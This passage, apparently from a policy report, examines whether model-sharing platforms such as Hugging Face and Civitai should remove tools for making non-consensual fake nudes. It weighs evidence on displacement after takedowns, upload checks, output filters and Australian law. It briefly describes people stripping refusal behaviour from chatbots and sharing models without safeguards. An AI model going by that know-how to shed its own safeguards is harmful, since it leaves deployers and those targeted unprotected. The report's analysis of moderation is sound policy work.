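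Most of those boys probably used an app or a Telegram bot, and Grok belongs to a company that makes its own model. This is the main weakness in the case against sharing platforms. There is good reason to think that easy tools increase the number of fake nudes, but much less direct evidence about how many of the extra ones depend on platforms like Hugging Face or Civitai. A platform that runs an undressing tool in the browser removes the same obstacle as those apps, so it should have a similar effect on anyone who finds it. The effect is likely to be smaller for a file that still needs a good graphics card and some patience, and greatest among people who value privacy over convenience.

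The tools abusers need can also change. *Deepfakes on Demand* covers a period when a convincing fake of a particular person usually required a LoRA, so Civitai's large collection was valuable to abusers. IWF's analysts now see models that need only a single photograph and no extra training. As these models spread, a LoRA of one woman's face makes less difference to whether somebody can abuse her, and a hosted image editor without safeguards makes more. A platform that removed its celebrity LoRAs but kept running such editors would still offer the newer means of abuse.

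The most important number in the worked example, the share of a platform's users who would have found another source, is still unknown. It could be 20% or 80%, and counts of models, hotline figures and even the Grok estimates don't measure it. The most direct way to find out is to watch where users go when a source closes.

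## What happens when one platform removes a model

When a platform removes a model, copies usually appear elsewhere. Opponents of removal often say this makes it pointless, but that is true only if people use the copies about as much as they used the originals. Few studies have measured this.

### Displacement as a share

Suppose people make 1,000 fake nudes a week with one site's models, and the site then deletes those models. If people make 600 more a week elsewhere as a result, displacement is 60% and the deletion prevents 400 fakes a week. More generally, if R is the fall in harmful use at the site that acted, and E is the rise elsewhere that its action caused, then

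D = E / R

and the action prevents R × (1 − D). D is 0 if everyone gives up and 1 if everyone carries on elsewhere as before. It could even exceed 1, if news of the ban attracts people who had never heard of such models.

To measure D, researchers would need to count the pictures people made, at the site and everywhere else, for some months before and after the ban. They would also need to estimate how much use elsewhere would have grown without the ban. If it would have grown by 200 pictures a week, only 400 of the extra 600 are due to displacement, and D is 40%. Nobody has such data for AI models. Researchers have instead counted files, forum posts and website visits, which can lead to very different estimates.

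### Civitai's ban and the archive

In early May 2025, Civitai tightened its rules on pornography and on models of real people to satisfy its card payment processor, but the processor dropped the site anyway. On May 20, Civitai announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that members would soon be unable to pay by card for memberships or Buzz, the site's virtual currency. The processor ended its service a day earlier than planned.

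Two days after that announcement, Civitai banned all models and images of real people. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) explains that specialist payment companies required the change before they would continue talks, and that Civitai had to complete it within the week. The update also cites new laws in the United States and Europe. The ban covered harmless material too, such as fan art of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones.

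Some members began saving models when Civitai first reported the pressure from its processor, and by May 27 more than 100 people had joined a chat server for this purpose, according to 404 Media. Many models became inaccessible sooner than they expected, and one archivist said that many thousands could no longer be backed up. A prolific member of a Telegram channel for making non-consensual pornography complained of being really affected by the loss.

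By mid-July, 404 Media had found over 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. The uploaders had given them bland names, so searching for a celebrity's name would not find them, and a separate website listed which file was which. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Later that month it removed some of the models that journalists had reported, but Transformer found many more from the same accounts in a brief search.

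### Why the copies don't give a rate

Dividing these 5,000 models by a count of Civitai's models does not give a displacement rate. *Deepfakes on Demand* had counted almost 35,000 models on Civitai, which would make the share about 14%. Wagner and Cetinic's records show that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, which is probably a better denominator and would make the share 10%.

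The researchers and the journalist counted different things. *Deepfakes on Demand* covers models that carried one tag in December 2024, five months before the ban. 404 Media's reporter took Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models and looked them up on the archivists' website. He would have missed any copies the archivists had not listed or people had put on other sites, so the number of re-uploads was probably higher than 5,000.

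Many people also had no need to move. Users had downloaded Civitai's celebrity models about 15 million times before the ban, and anyone who had kept a copy could go on using it at home, so their use wasn't displaced. These private copies instead reduce R, the amount of harm the ban could prevent, though nobody knows by how much.

The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody measured how much people used the copies. The 5,000 copied files, a tenth of the total, could account for half of the earlier use if the archivists saved the most popular models first, or for almost none of it if few people learned of the website that identified them.

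*It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports a brief rise in the sharing of models and other tools in July and August 2025 on 4chan, an anonymous forum with a board where people request fake pornography. The paper suggests that Civitai's ban may have pushed this sharing there. The evidence is only suggestive, and the timing fits loosely, since people who lost their usual source in May would presumably have started looking for another before July.

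By early 2026, people on that board were getting such files mainly from one archive, which preserves models deleted from other sites. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 41 days of posts. These linked to 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexually explicit. Nearly all were on the archive, and almost all of those had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. The original host had deleted 63% of them at least once, yet people could still download them.

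This shows that deleted models can survive for a long time, but not that 63% of them do. Cui and colleagues counted only links that still worked, most of them to a site that exists to keep deleted files, so their sample could not have included models that had disappeared completely.

Research datasets last just as long, even though most of their users have no reason to hide. In 2019, after press reports about privacy, Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million photographs of faces, and Duke University withdrew DukeMTMC, which contained surveillance video of people on its campus. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), by Kenneth Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan, examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited these two datasets or a third one. Researchers kept using both withdrawn datasets because other people still hosted copies and edited versions.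 Models trained on the photographs also remained available. Many of these researchers worked at universities and published under their own names, so clear instructions to stop might have worked better on them than on a collector of fake pornography.

### A deepfake site closes

MrDeepFakes, for years the best-known site for sharing deepfake pornography, closed in the same month as Civitai's ban. On May 5, 2025, a notice on its homepage said that a "critical service provider" had withdrawn for good and that lost data made it impossible to continue, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes publishing such images a federal crime. MrDeepFakes had grown out of an earlier ban in 2018, when Reddit shut its deepfakes forum and many members moved to the site, according to *How to Stop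 Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for the effects on 4chan and two large pornographic forums that they do not name. They treated the vote and the closure as a single event because the two were so close together. For each forum, they combined sections unrelated to deepfakes into a weighted average that had closely followed the deepfake section before the event. They used this average, called a synthetic control, to estimate how the deepfake section would have developed without the event.

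To check whether the differences could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if it had been the one affected.

| Forum and measure | Average weekly difference from the estimate | Greater than in every comparison section? |
|---|---|---|
| Forum A, deepfake posts | +737 | Yes |
| Forum A, newly active deepfake contributors | +111 | Yes |
| Forum B, posts tagged "AI-generated" | +103 | Yes |
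| Forum B, posts tagged "Fakes" | +17 | No |
| Forum B, posts tagged "Celebrities" | −65 | No |
| 4chan, posts on the requests board | +3,294 | Yes, but with only nine comparisons |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the event mostly moved activity to other sites instead of suppressing it. Their evidence that deepfake activity on these forums did not fall is strong, but it is less clear that the event caused the increases. On Forum A the rise began in mid-March, before the vote or the closure. They say users may have been anticipating the law or reacting to a British deadline for websites to assess illegal content. Their method also can't separate displacement from the spread of better and cheaper AI tools, which would increase posts about deepfakes but not posts in the other sections.

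The increases also look too large to have come only from former MrDeepFakes users. Earlier researchers had counted 48,734 posts there, or about 130 a week over the site's seven years. Forum A alone gained more than five times that number. MrDeepFakes may have been much busier than average by the end, but general growth probably explains much of the increase. The study has no figures for how much activity stopped when MrDeepFakes closed, so it can't be used to calculate D.

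The increase on 4chan is particularly hard to interpret. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the board, 86% were requests for fakes, often of girlfriends, colleagues or classmates. But *It Takes a Forum* found that very few requests on 4chan were fulfilled between June and November 2025. People who lose a source of fakes or tools may start asking strangers for help, so requests could rise even while the number of pictures falls.

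Displacement may also change who gets hurt. MrDeepFakes allowed only fakes of celebrities, while 4chan's board has no such limit, and Cui and colleagues classed 55.8% of the fakes they found there as showing non-celebrities. They contrast this with 4.7% in earlier studies, but those studies covered places that favoured or required celebrities, so the difference doesn't prove that abusers changed their targets. Still, if even a few MrDeepFakes users moved to 4chan and started making fakes of people they knew, closing the site led to harm that can't be measured by counting posts.

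US authorities have since seized two more deepfake sites, and the investigation led to an arrest in Nice, according to ThaiCERT's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Deepfake Non-Consensual Intimate Image Websites*. Nobody seems to have published data on where those sites' users went.

### Attack-for-hire websites

The best measurements of displacement come from another kind of online abuse. A booter is a website that, for a fee, knocks other people offline by flooding their connection with traffic, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Prices start at a few dollars a month, and some customers are teenagers who want to disrupt an online exam or beat someone at a game. Like a page that undresses people in photographs, a booter lets people with hardly any skill do something they otherwise couldn't. Unlike making a fake nude at home, the attacks leave traces that researchers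 can count.

In December 2018, the FBI seized 15 booter sites. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found only a temporary fall in attack traffic, and one booter was soon running again at a new address. On December 14, 2022, police took down 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating at the time. In May 2023 they seized 11, nine of which they had seized before. British police also set up fake booters, which warned anyone who registered that DDoS attacks are illegal.

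In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) tracked both the websites and the attacks. The researchers ran the page that visitors to the seized sites landed on, so they could see who was still trying to get in. They counted attacks using two networks of decoy machines, alerts from a security company's customers, and booters' self-reported totals.

Of the 48 booters, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. But their new addresses attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones, even though most had nearly the same name. On this evidence alone, the takedown looks like a great success with little displacement.

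The number of attacks fell by 20–40%, but only for about six weeks. Vu and colleagues suspect that even this drop exaggerates the effect of the seizures, because attacks often dip around Christmas. The number then recovered, mostly because small new booters had set up. A second round of seizures in May had no clear effect on the number of attacks, and all 11 seized sites returned.

Displacement was far from complete for the first six weeks and close to 100% afterwards. If attacks fell by 30% for six weeks, the police prevented about 1.8 weeks' worth of attacks, or 3.5% of a year's total. That helped the people who would otherwise have been attacked, but it is a small benefit for an operation involving several countries.

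Even if few people ever used the 5,000 copies on Hugging Face, abuse may not have fallen after Civitai's ban, because people could have switched to different tools. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reports that ten leading nudifier sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. So people still had plenty of other tools after the ban. The small rise doesn't suggest a rush towards those sites, though visit counts don't measure attacks or show where any new users came from.

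### What makes displacement more or less complete

These cases suggest that displacement depends first on whether somebody has to keep the tool running. A downloaded LoRA works for years without maintenance, but a booter or a hosted nudifier stops when its operator gives up, as 23 of the 48 booter operators apparently did in December 2022. Someone else can open a new one, but they must find computers, attract customers and accept the risk of arrest. Unless equally convenient tools replace it, removing a hosted tool should therefore do more good than removing a file that thousands of people already have.

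If a free Space for making fake nudes is removed, its users already have many alternatives. Cui and colleagues cite commercial nudifiers that charge as little as $0.06 per image. Most of the Space's users could afford that, though having to enter payment details would put some off.

Copies also do less harm if they are hard to find. The archivists made their files hard for moderators to recognise, which also hid them from casual users, who would need to know about the separate website. Booters suffered when search engines stopped listing them. Search advertisements can also deter people. Between December 2017 and June 2018, British police bought advertisements warning people who searched for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues summarise 2019 research by Ben Collier and others, which found that attacks on British targets stayed level for about six months while attacks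 on other countries rose. The advertisements cost a few thousand pounds, and the effect disappeared soon after they stopped.

If several platforms act together, there are fewer good alternatives. In July 2025, Tensor.Art, a competitor of Civitai, "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and depictions of celebrities, also under pressure from payment companies (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*). Had Hugging Face refused the re-uploads at the same time, the archivists would have needed another free, reliable host that could handle thousands of large files. They would probably have found one, but casual users might have been less willing to download files from it. But cooperation doesn't guarantee success. Several technology companies tried to shut down a forum for hate and harassment in late 2022, and it recovered within months (Vu and colleagues).

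Cutting off payments works well against businesses but badly against volunteers. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters in 2017, the booters' revenue dropped sharply, but they switched to cryptocurrency. Pressure from payment companies got Civitai to adopt new rules within a few weeks, which years of critical press coverage had not done. The new rules also helped its business. Civitai later said that card payments had returned through Stripe on a separate site, Civitai Green, because partners could see how much control it had over its content. The archivists were giving the models away, so payment companies had no way to pressure them.

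Payment companies are also poor judges of what a platform should host. They want to avoid risk to themselves, and have little reason to distinguish a model that generates sexual images of a schoolteacher from one that generates Harrison Ford in a hat. The person who made the Ford model can't easily appeal to a bank. Civitai's ban was worth having, but it would be better if platforms wrote narrower rules before a payment company forced broad ones on them.

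### "Someone else would host it" as an excuse

The argument that someone else would host a file excuses a platform only if displacement is complete or nearly so. None of this evidence shows that displacement was that high for models of real people, or that it was low. The booter example suggests that a single ban is unlikely to end the abuse.

How much misuse a removal must prevent to be justified depends on how much legitimate users lose. If people use certain models to make 1,000 fake nudes a week, and 80% of that misuse moves elsewhere when the models are removed, the removal still prevents 200 a week. Preventing even 20 a week would justify deleting sexual add-ons of real women who never agreed to them, because almost nobody has a legitimate use for those files. The same 2% reduction would be a poor reason to remove a general image editor that shops and film-makers rely on, and the platform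 should look for a precaution that burdens its other users less.

A temporary reduction can also be worthwhile. A six-week fall in attacks spares the people who would have been attacked in those weeks. If copies of a model take months to spread, a schoolboy who wanted to humiliate a classmate may lose interest in the meantime. *Taking Down Booters* (Vu and colleagues, Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025) argues that it would be a win if booters stopped being casual tools for teenagers and became a niche service for committed criminals. The same is true of nudifiers, since many of the known culprits are teenagers using whatever is easy.

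The excuse that someone else will host a removed model is especially weak for the platform that receives the copies. In the summer of 2025, Hugging Face was that platform for Civitai's models. The displacement resulted partly from Hugging Face's own decisions, so it could hardly cite displacement as a reason to do nothing.

Platforms can also reduce displacement by not announcing a ban in advance. Civitai's early warnings gave the archivists a few weeks' head start. Advance notice is fair to people whose harmless work is about to be deleted, but a platform could instead remove every sexual model immediately and send those people private copies afterwards. Because so many deleted models survive in the archive, Cui and colleagues advise platforms to focus on preventing harmful models from being published in the first place.

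## What a platform can do and what it costs

To stop harmful models before publication, a platform has to check uploads as they arrive. Hugging Face gained an average of more than 2,000 new models a day between August 2023 and November 2026, too many for staff to examine by hand. But most of these models have nothing to do with pictures of people, and some checks cost almost nothing per file. So whether a platform meets the capacity condition depends on the measure and the kind of model.

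### Questions at upload

The cheapest measure is to require uploaders to state on a form whether a model depicts a real person, whether that person agreed, and whether it was made for sexual content. People often answer honestly when the answer has no consequences for them. On Civitai, tens of thousands of add-ons were flagged as depicting a real person while the site still allowed them. A ban gives uploaders a reason to lie, but staff can then close an account for the false answer without arguing about what the model is for.

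Model cards could serve the same purpose, but uploaders often leave out even basic facts. Some are candid, and Stokel-Walker found one who advertised that his model refused just 7.5% of harmful requests. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face already requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps" against the use of their models for child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, so it could ask on the upload form what steps they took. Honest uploaders would do most of the extra work. A hobbyist with one model would need only a few minutes, but a laboratory that publishes hundreds of intermediate versions would need a way to answer once for all of them.

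### Licences that restrict use

Unlike an ordinary open source licence, a use-restricting licence lists purposes for which people may not use a model. The OpenRAIL licences require anyone who shares an adapted version to pass these restrictions on. Stable Diffusion came out under such a licence in 2022, so people who publish versions of it are supposed to apply the same restrictions to their own users.

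A licence can't physically stop anybody. To enforce it, the developer has to discover the breach, identify a user who is often anonymous, and go to court. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. A woman depicted in a fake nude usually can't enforce the licence because she isn't a party to it. Nobody seems to have measured how many users comply.

Licences are more useful to a platform's own staff, who can remove a model for breaching its developer's terms without first writing their own rule. Gorwa and Veale call such practices creative but "potentially unsustainable". The developer chooses the terms, so an abuser can start from a model whose licence has no restrictions. Licences also create work for legitimate businesses, whose lawyers have to read each set of conditions.

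### Names, tags and sample pictures

A program can search every new listing for a real person's name next to sexual terms and run a nudity detector on the sample pictures that many uploaders include. This takes very little computing. *Deepfakes on Demand* identified almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake models through this kind of metadata. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that some tools on the site were explicitly intended for making fake nudes of sitting members of Congress and a top American judge. Checking listings against a list of well-known names would probably have caught them.

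Such a list can't include every private person, and uploaders can choose bland names, as the people who copied Civitai's models did. The check therefore works best on uploaders who want strangers to find their files. Those files are also the most important to catch, because a model nobody can find does less harm.

Even a clear description may not show what a model is meant to be used for. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and in 2024 Andrew Arditi and his colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refuses. Other people now remove that part and share the modified models. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as lacking safeguards. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, says this only "turns a model into an answering machine", while Arditi feels "a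 bit torn".

Hugging Face bans models designed for unauthorised access or malicious code, but a model without refusals may have been built for other purposes. The company's own staff needed one to investigate the July break-in. A tag indicating that a model lacks refusals is a reason to check its description, and if the description advertises attacks, that is a reason to remove the model. In early October Hugging Face removed one model that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. It left up others with similar marketing, though a text search would have found them, and did not tell Stokel-Walker why.

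### Testing what a model produces

Staff who don't trust the label can test the model by running it. On August 5, 2026, a week after publishing its audit, AI Forensics announced a prototype that does this automatically for image-editing Spaces. The program submits a picture to a Space, then uses a nudity detector to check whether the result is sexual and a face recogniser to check whether the person's face still matches the original. If both are true, the Space can produce non-consensual intimate images (NCII).

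The face comparison makes the test much fairer than a nudity detector alone because, as Bouchaud and Faddoul point out, people also make explicit pictures for consensual reasons. Both parts of the test use free, existing software.

In August the prototype found several Spaces that could make NCII, but Bouchaud and Faddoul don't report how many it tested, how often it was wrong, or what it cost to run. They acknowledge that the threshold for a matching face is arbitrary. They also acknowledge that nudity detectors miss some abuse, since users of their decoy Spaces also asked for sexual poses in which the woman stayed dressed. The prototype can't detect a tool that fakes celebrities from a written name, because there is no original picture to compare. An operator who learned how the test worked could also try to make the Space produce harmless images only during tests.

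A bigger difficulty is what to do about a model that fails. Most of the models in the AI Forensics audit would fail, although they power general image editors. A platform that deleted every downloadable model that failed would remove many of the editors that fashion shops and film-makers use. For a Space, the platform can take the much milder step of asking the operator to add a filter and retake the test.

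### Editing an add-on before sharing it

A platform could also edit a file so that it no longer does one particular thing, as *LoRAShield* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes for LoRAs. Suppose an actress wants to share a LoRA of her own face for fan art but not for pornography. She tells the platform which idea to remove, and the platform edits the file before anyone can download it.

A LoRA adds a correction D = BA to a grid W in the original model. The grids in question turn the words of a prompt, in the form of lists of numbers, into instructions for the picture. Let u be the list for the unwanted idea, such as "nude", and v the list for a contrasting one, such as "clothed". The method looks for a new correction E that makes the following sum as small as possible:

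‖u(W + E) − v(W + D)‖² + η‖E − D‖²

The first term is small when the edited file treats "nude" as the original file treated "clothed". The second is small when the edit changes little else, and the number η sets how much this second term counts. Because an abuser could type a synonym instead, a language model supplies five synonyms and five opposites. The method also accounts for small worst-case changes to the weights. Finally, it compresses E back into two thin grids, so the result is again an ordinary LoRA file.

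An edit takes about 14 seconds and 0.23 gigabytes of graphics memory. Earlier methods, which edit a complete image model, took between six minutes and eight hours. At 14 seconds per edit, a single processor could edit all 221,304 add-ons in Wagner and Cetinic's records of Civitai in about 36 days, so computing would not be a serious obstacle even for a small company.

In tests with three image models and two artistic styles, editing the add-on files lowered nudity detector scores from 0.28–0.74 to 0.02–0.13. Harmless prompts still worked about as well as before. When Chen and colleagues combined an edited file with a second add-on, meant for changing people's clothes, the score was 0.08, compared with 0.70 without the edit.

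These results are promising, but they provide little evidence about fakes of real women. The nudity comparison covered two style files, 3D rendering and pixel art, and left out the test files depicting a cat and Donald Trump. Chen and colleagues combined one of the style files with a celebrity add-on, but the score was only 0.06 even without the edit, so there was almost nothing to remove. They did not test what happens when an abuser retrains the edited file or uses it with a different image model, because they expect either change to spoil the pictures.

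They concede that a determined person could make pictures with the edited file and train a new LoRA on them, but they aim to make casual misuse harder. More importantly, their method assumes that the file's owner will cooperate. A stranger who uploads a LoRA of a classmate won't ask for an edit, so the platform would have to impose one on every file that depicts a person. That would protect many people with little downside, although adult performers who sell their own likeness would need an exemption. These edits wouldn't help against image editors that work from a single photograph.

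### Gating and ranking

A platform can require anything from a click to a verified identity before someone downloads a file. A click does almost nothing to prevent misuse. Stokel-Walker describes a model without safeguards whose files anyone could download after accepting some conditions. Requiring approval is stricter, but on Hugging Face the person who published a model normally decides who gets it, so approval doesn't help when the publisher is the one enabling misuse.

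Identity checks should deter more people, since some offenders fear exposure more than inconvenience. They would also deter honest users with something to lose, such as a researcher who studies her own government's surveillance tools. A student might miss a deadline while waiting for approval. A single person who gets through can also repost the file elsewhere. Nobody seems to have measured how many harmful downloads gating prevents, or how many useful ones.

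Staff can also take the gentler step of leaving a file online but excluding it from search results, trending lists and recommendations. People with a direct link can still reach it, so this mainly affects newcomers and casual visitors. It costs the platform very little, and a mistake is easy to reverse and leaves existing users' links working, so it is a sensible first response to an uncertain case. It is a poor response to a sexual model of a named woman, because her abusers can share the link.

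A small review team can achieve a lot if misuse depends on a few files. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that a small number of models produce a disproportionate share of sexual AI video online, and that variants of these models spread largely through a few sites such as Civitai. A platform that reviewed only its most popular video models would therefore cover much of that supply.

### Filters on models that the platform runs

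When a platform runs a model itself, it can use a filter to block requests, check uploaded photographs or withhold results. The user can't switch the filter off because they never have a copy of the program.

Users who download a model's weights control everything about how it runs. Someone who runs Stable Diffusion at home, for example, can skip its safety checker. Open-source defenders described in The Next Web believe that safeguards belong in the model rather than with the host. A safeguard inside the weights is harder to remove than a separate checker, but people have still removed refusals from thousands of chatbots. The platform therefore has to make any useful decision about a downloadable model before the user downloads it.

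In December 2023, Civitai and its computing supplier, OctoML, showed how quickly companies can add filters. Members entered prompts on Civitai's website, and OctoML generated the pictures on rented Amazon servers. 404 Media reported that OctoML's own staff had seen pictures that "could be categorized as child pornography". 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes three measures that the two companies introduced within days.

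Civitai began blocking prompts that combined a celebrity's name with a sexual term. In 404 Media's tests, the block worked for Taylor Swift and Miley Cyrus, but the site still made sexual images of other celebrities. A list of names misses people who aren't on it, whether the platform is checking prompts or uploads.

Civitai also introduced an "embedding", a small file that steers a model's output, to make images less likely to show children. Its system added the file automatically whenever a prompt contained a mature theme, and had done so for more than 1.4 million images by the evening of the first day. This shows that a platform can apply a safeguard at large scale, but the count doesn't measure whether the safeguard works. Civitai promised only to steer the model "as much as possible" within the limits of the technology.

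OctoML's filter examined the finished pictures. It blocked the prompt "woman nude" altogether, even when the woman depicted wasn't a real person. A Civitai community manager called the filter "very conservative" and expected it to block safe images. Users who thought it had made a mistake could complain to OctoML, but neither company published an error rate.

OctoML then ended the contract, and Civitai told its members it was looking for a supplier that "believes in the open source way". By Saturday morning it had found a candidate and said sexual images could be back the next day. A supplier can therefore force a change overnight, but the change may last only until the platform finds another supplier. Civitai's later filters did not stop all misuse either. Chen and colleagues report that, in a small trial, they used Civitai's own generator to misuse LoRAs that other members had uploaded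 for harmless purposes.

### Is filtering Hugging Face possible?

Wired reported that Hugging Face said it can't technically filter prompts or scan outputs across its platform. Wired also reported that the company admitted to a "gap" in its safeguards and said it was working on it. In a letter dated July 30, 2026, Senator Hassan asked the company to explain both.

Hugging Face may well be unable to build a filter that works on every possible Space, because a Space can contain almost any program. One edits photographs, another plays chess, and a third passes requests to an outside service. Hugging Face supplies the computer, but it can't easily tell which part of an unknown program's traffic is a prompt and which part is a picture.

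AI Forensics answered that most Spaces aren't so unusual. According to Bouchaud and Faddoul, 83% of the 55 most "trending" image-editing Spaces use Gradio, a standard toolkit for building demos. Gradio gives each demo an interface that other programs can use, so an automated test can send requests to most of these Spaces without anyone studying their code. Hugging Face has owned Gradio since 2021, which should make it easier to offer a standard filter.

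The two sides are partly discussing different things. The prototype occasionally visits a Space and tests what it can do, while Hugging Face was talking about inspecting every user's request on every Space. AI Forensics has not shown that inspecting every request is possible, but it doesn't need to. Hugging Face could require a filter on image-editing Spaces that receive free computing, then use automatic tests to find operators who had not installed one. This would miss some Spaces but would still be far better than in June, when only 3% had any check on their output. The capacity condition requires only that a platform can reduce harm at an acceptable cost, so the impossibility of a perfect filter does little to justify having almost no filters.

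Answers to Hassan's questions would settle much of this. In the Joint Economic Committee letter, she asked whether Hugging Face had ever tried either kind of filtering and which specific limitations had prevented it. She also asked what review a Space went through before it became public, how many Spaces the company had identified as capable of making NCII, and how many it had removed. She requested answers by August 20, but no reply appears to be public as of early December. Hugging Face does not seem to have announced a general filter for Spaces since then, though it may have answered privately or improved its checks without saying so.

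Outsiders can at least test Spaces and read the code of public ones, which is harder with commercial undressing sites. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the biggest sites were still online on December 2 and that nobody could verify their safeguards. If strict rules pushed image editors off open platforms and onto closed sites, auditors could no longer see how they work.

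### Reports and appeals

Every automatic check misses something, so a platform also needs reports from people, who can spot what a program can't recognise, such as a model of a private person. But the woman depicted has to find the model first, and someone who finds a fake of herself seldom knows which model made it. Hassan asked Hugging Face how such a person could notify the company, because its public discussion threads are a poor way to do so.

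Relying on reports shifts the work of finding misuse from the platform to victims and journalists. It is also a slow way to stop repeat offenders if staff delete only the reported files, as Hugging Face did after Transformer's 2025 report. A moderator who confirms one sexual model of a real woman should check the uploader's other files. The platform can also store a digital fingerprint of the deleted file and block exact copies, although even a slight change to the weights produces a new fingerprint.

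Uploaders need a way to object, because some reports are mistaken or malicious. Hugging Face's policy lets an uploader dispute some removals with a "counter-notification", which staff review to see whether it meets the legal requirements. The policy also provides for telling the original claimant about the dispute. This resembles copyright procedure, where two parties argue over who owns something. Passing the parties' details back and forth would be dangerous in cases involving intimate images, since the uploader may be the victim's former partner. Staff should hear the objection without telling the uploader who complained, and keep the file offline while they decide.

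### The same uploads on a small and a large platform

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 image add-ons a month, of which 100 are sexual models of real people. An automatic check catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 198 (2%) of the 9,900 harmless files. If the platform deleted everything the check flagged, more than two thirds of its deletions would be mistakes.

People therefore have to review the 288 flagged files. At five minutes each, that takes 24 hours a month, which costs $14,400 a year at $50 an hour. A minute of computing for every upload, at $2 an hour, adds about $4,000. Building and maintaining the check costs $200,000 a year.

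| | Small platform | Large platform |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $2 million | $200 million |
| Building and maintaining the check | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Computing and human review | $18,400 | $18,400 |
| Total | $218,400 | $218,400 |
| Share of revenue | 10.9% | 0.1% |
| Share of revenue with a free shared check that costs $20,000 a year to maintain | 1.9% | 0.02% |

Both platforms do the same work, but the cost could ruin the small one. Because nearly all of that cost is in building the check, it would be better for large companies to share their tools than to exempt small platforms, which would give abusers an obvious place to go. AI Forensics' use of free software suggests that such sharing is possible. A small platform could also avoid much of the expense by not running image editors or not accepting models of real people. A platform run by volunteers with no revenue would still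 struggle to find 24 hours a month for the work.

No platform seems to have published its real costs or its rate of wrongful removals. Without those figures, outsiders can't check a company's claim that preventing misuse is too expensive.

### Who pays for mistakes

A nudity filter's mistakes affect artists, sex educators and people who make lawful erotica much more than they affect someone who designs chairs. Bouchaud and Semenzin expressly take no position against pornography, and a rule about real people's faces fits that position better than OctoML's filter did. But comparing faces can't establish consent, because the program couldn't distinguish a performer editing her own photographs from a stranger who had copied them. A platform could let the performer verify her identity, or it could refuse to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph. Refusing would inconvenience her, but she has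 other ways to make such pictures, and a stranger's victim can't undo one.

Researchers are mostly at risk from rules that judge a downloadable model by what it could do. A researcher who studies how refusals work needs models with the refusals removed, and one who builds a detector for fake nudes needs examples to test it on. Restricting free Spaces would hardly affect either, since both can run models themselves. Platforms therefore have a strong reason to put the strictest checks on models that run on their servers, and to require evidence of a model's purpose before deleting its weights.

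Strict checks can also concentrate power. If only rich companies can afford them, developers will have fewer places to publish, and the owners of the remaining platforms will decide what everyone else can share. Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face adds to this worry. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as part of Nvidia's effort to increase its control over the software and tools behind AI. A year earlier, according to Fortune, Hugging Face had reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia because its founders wanted to stay independent.

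Nvidia promises that Hugging Face will remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem, but a moderator it employs might one day have to decide whether to remove a model that competes with Nvidia's own, or software that helps people use a rival's chips. Narrow rules would make that position harder to abuse. A vague power to remove anything "potentially harmful" could easily become a pretext for removing a competitor's language model, while a ban on making fake nudes of real people would be hard to misuse in that way. Outsiders could also check for favouritism if the company published each removal and the rule it applied, without naming the victims.

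## What the law requires of model-sharing platforms

Most laws against fake nudes and child abuse images target people who make or publish the pictures, so what they require of a site that shares models is not obvious. Australia is an exception because its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has written duties specifically for companies like Hugging Face.

### Australia's standard

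Industry associations originally drafted these rules. According to eSafety's *Explanatory Statement* (2024), the Commissioner rejected their draft in May 2023 because it did not protect the public well enough, and then wrote a binding standard.

eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) has been in force since December 22, 2024. It defines a "model distribution platform" as an online service that lets users upload machine learning models and has making such models available as one of its purposes. The definition excludes developers that only publish their own models. Foreign companies have to comply as far as they serve people in Australia.

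The main duties concern child sexual exploitation material and "pro-terror" material, which promotes terrorism or gives instruction in it. Under section 13(3), the platform's terms of use must require anyone who uploads a model to have taken "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that people will use it to generate either kind of material. The terms must also let the platform suspend users, restrict or delete the model, or end the contract if someone uses it that way.

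The platform must then use those powers. If it becomes aware that an uploader took no appropriate steps, section 13(5) requires it to enforce its terms, and in court it would have to produce evidence of what it did. Under section 15(4), the platform must also take appropriate action once it becomes aware that an account holder or a user in Australia has used a model for such material, even if nobody has broken the terms. That action can include limiting access to the model.

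To decide which measures are appropriate, the platform has to consider how much each would reduce the risk and whether it is proportionate, given the size and reach of the service. This flexibility lets the platform treat a general image editor more leniently than an add-on made for abuse. But the standard gives uploaders little guidance. A hobbyist can't tell whether a warning on the model card would be enough, or whether he should have removed nude pictures from the training data.

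### What eSafety left out

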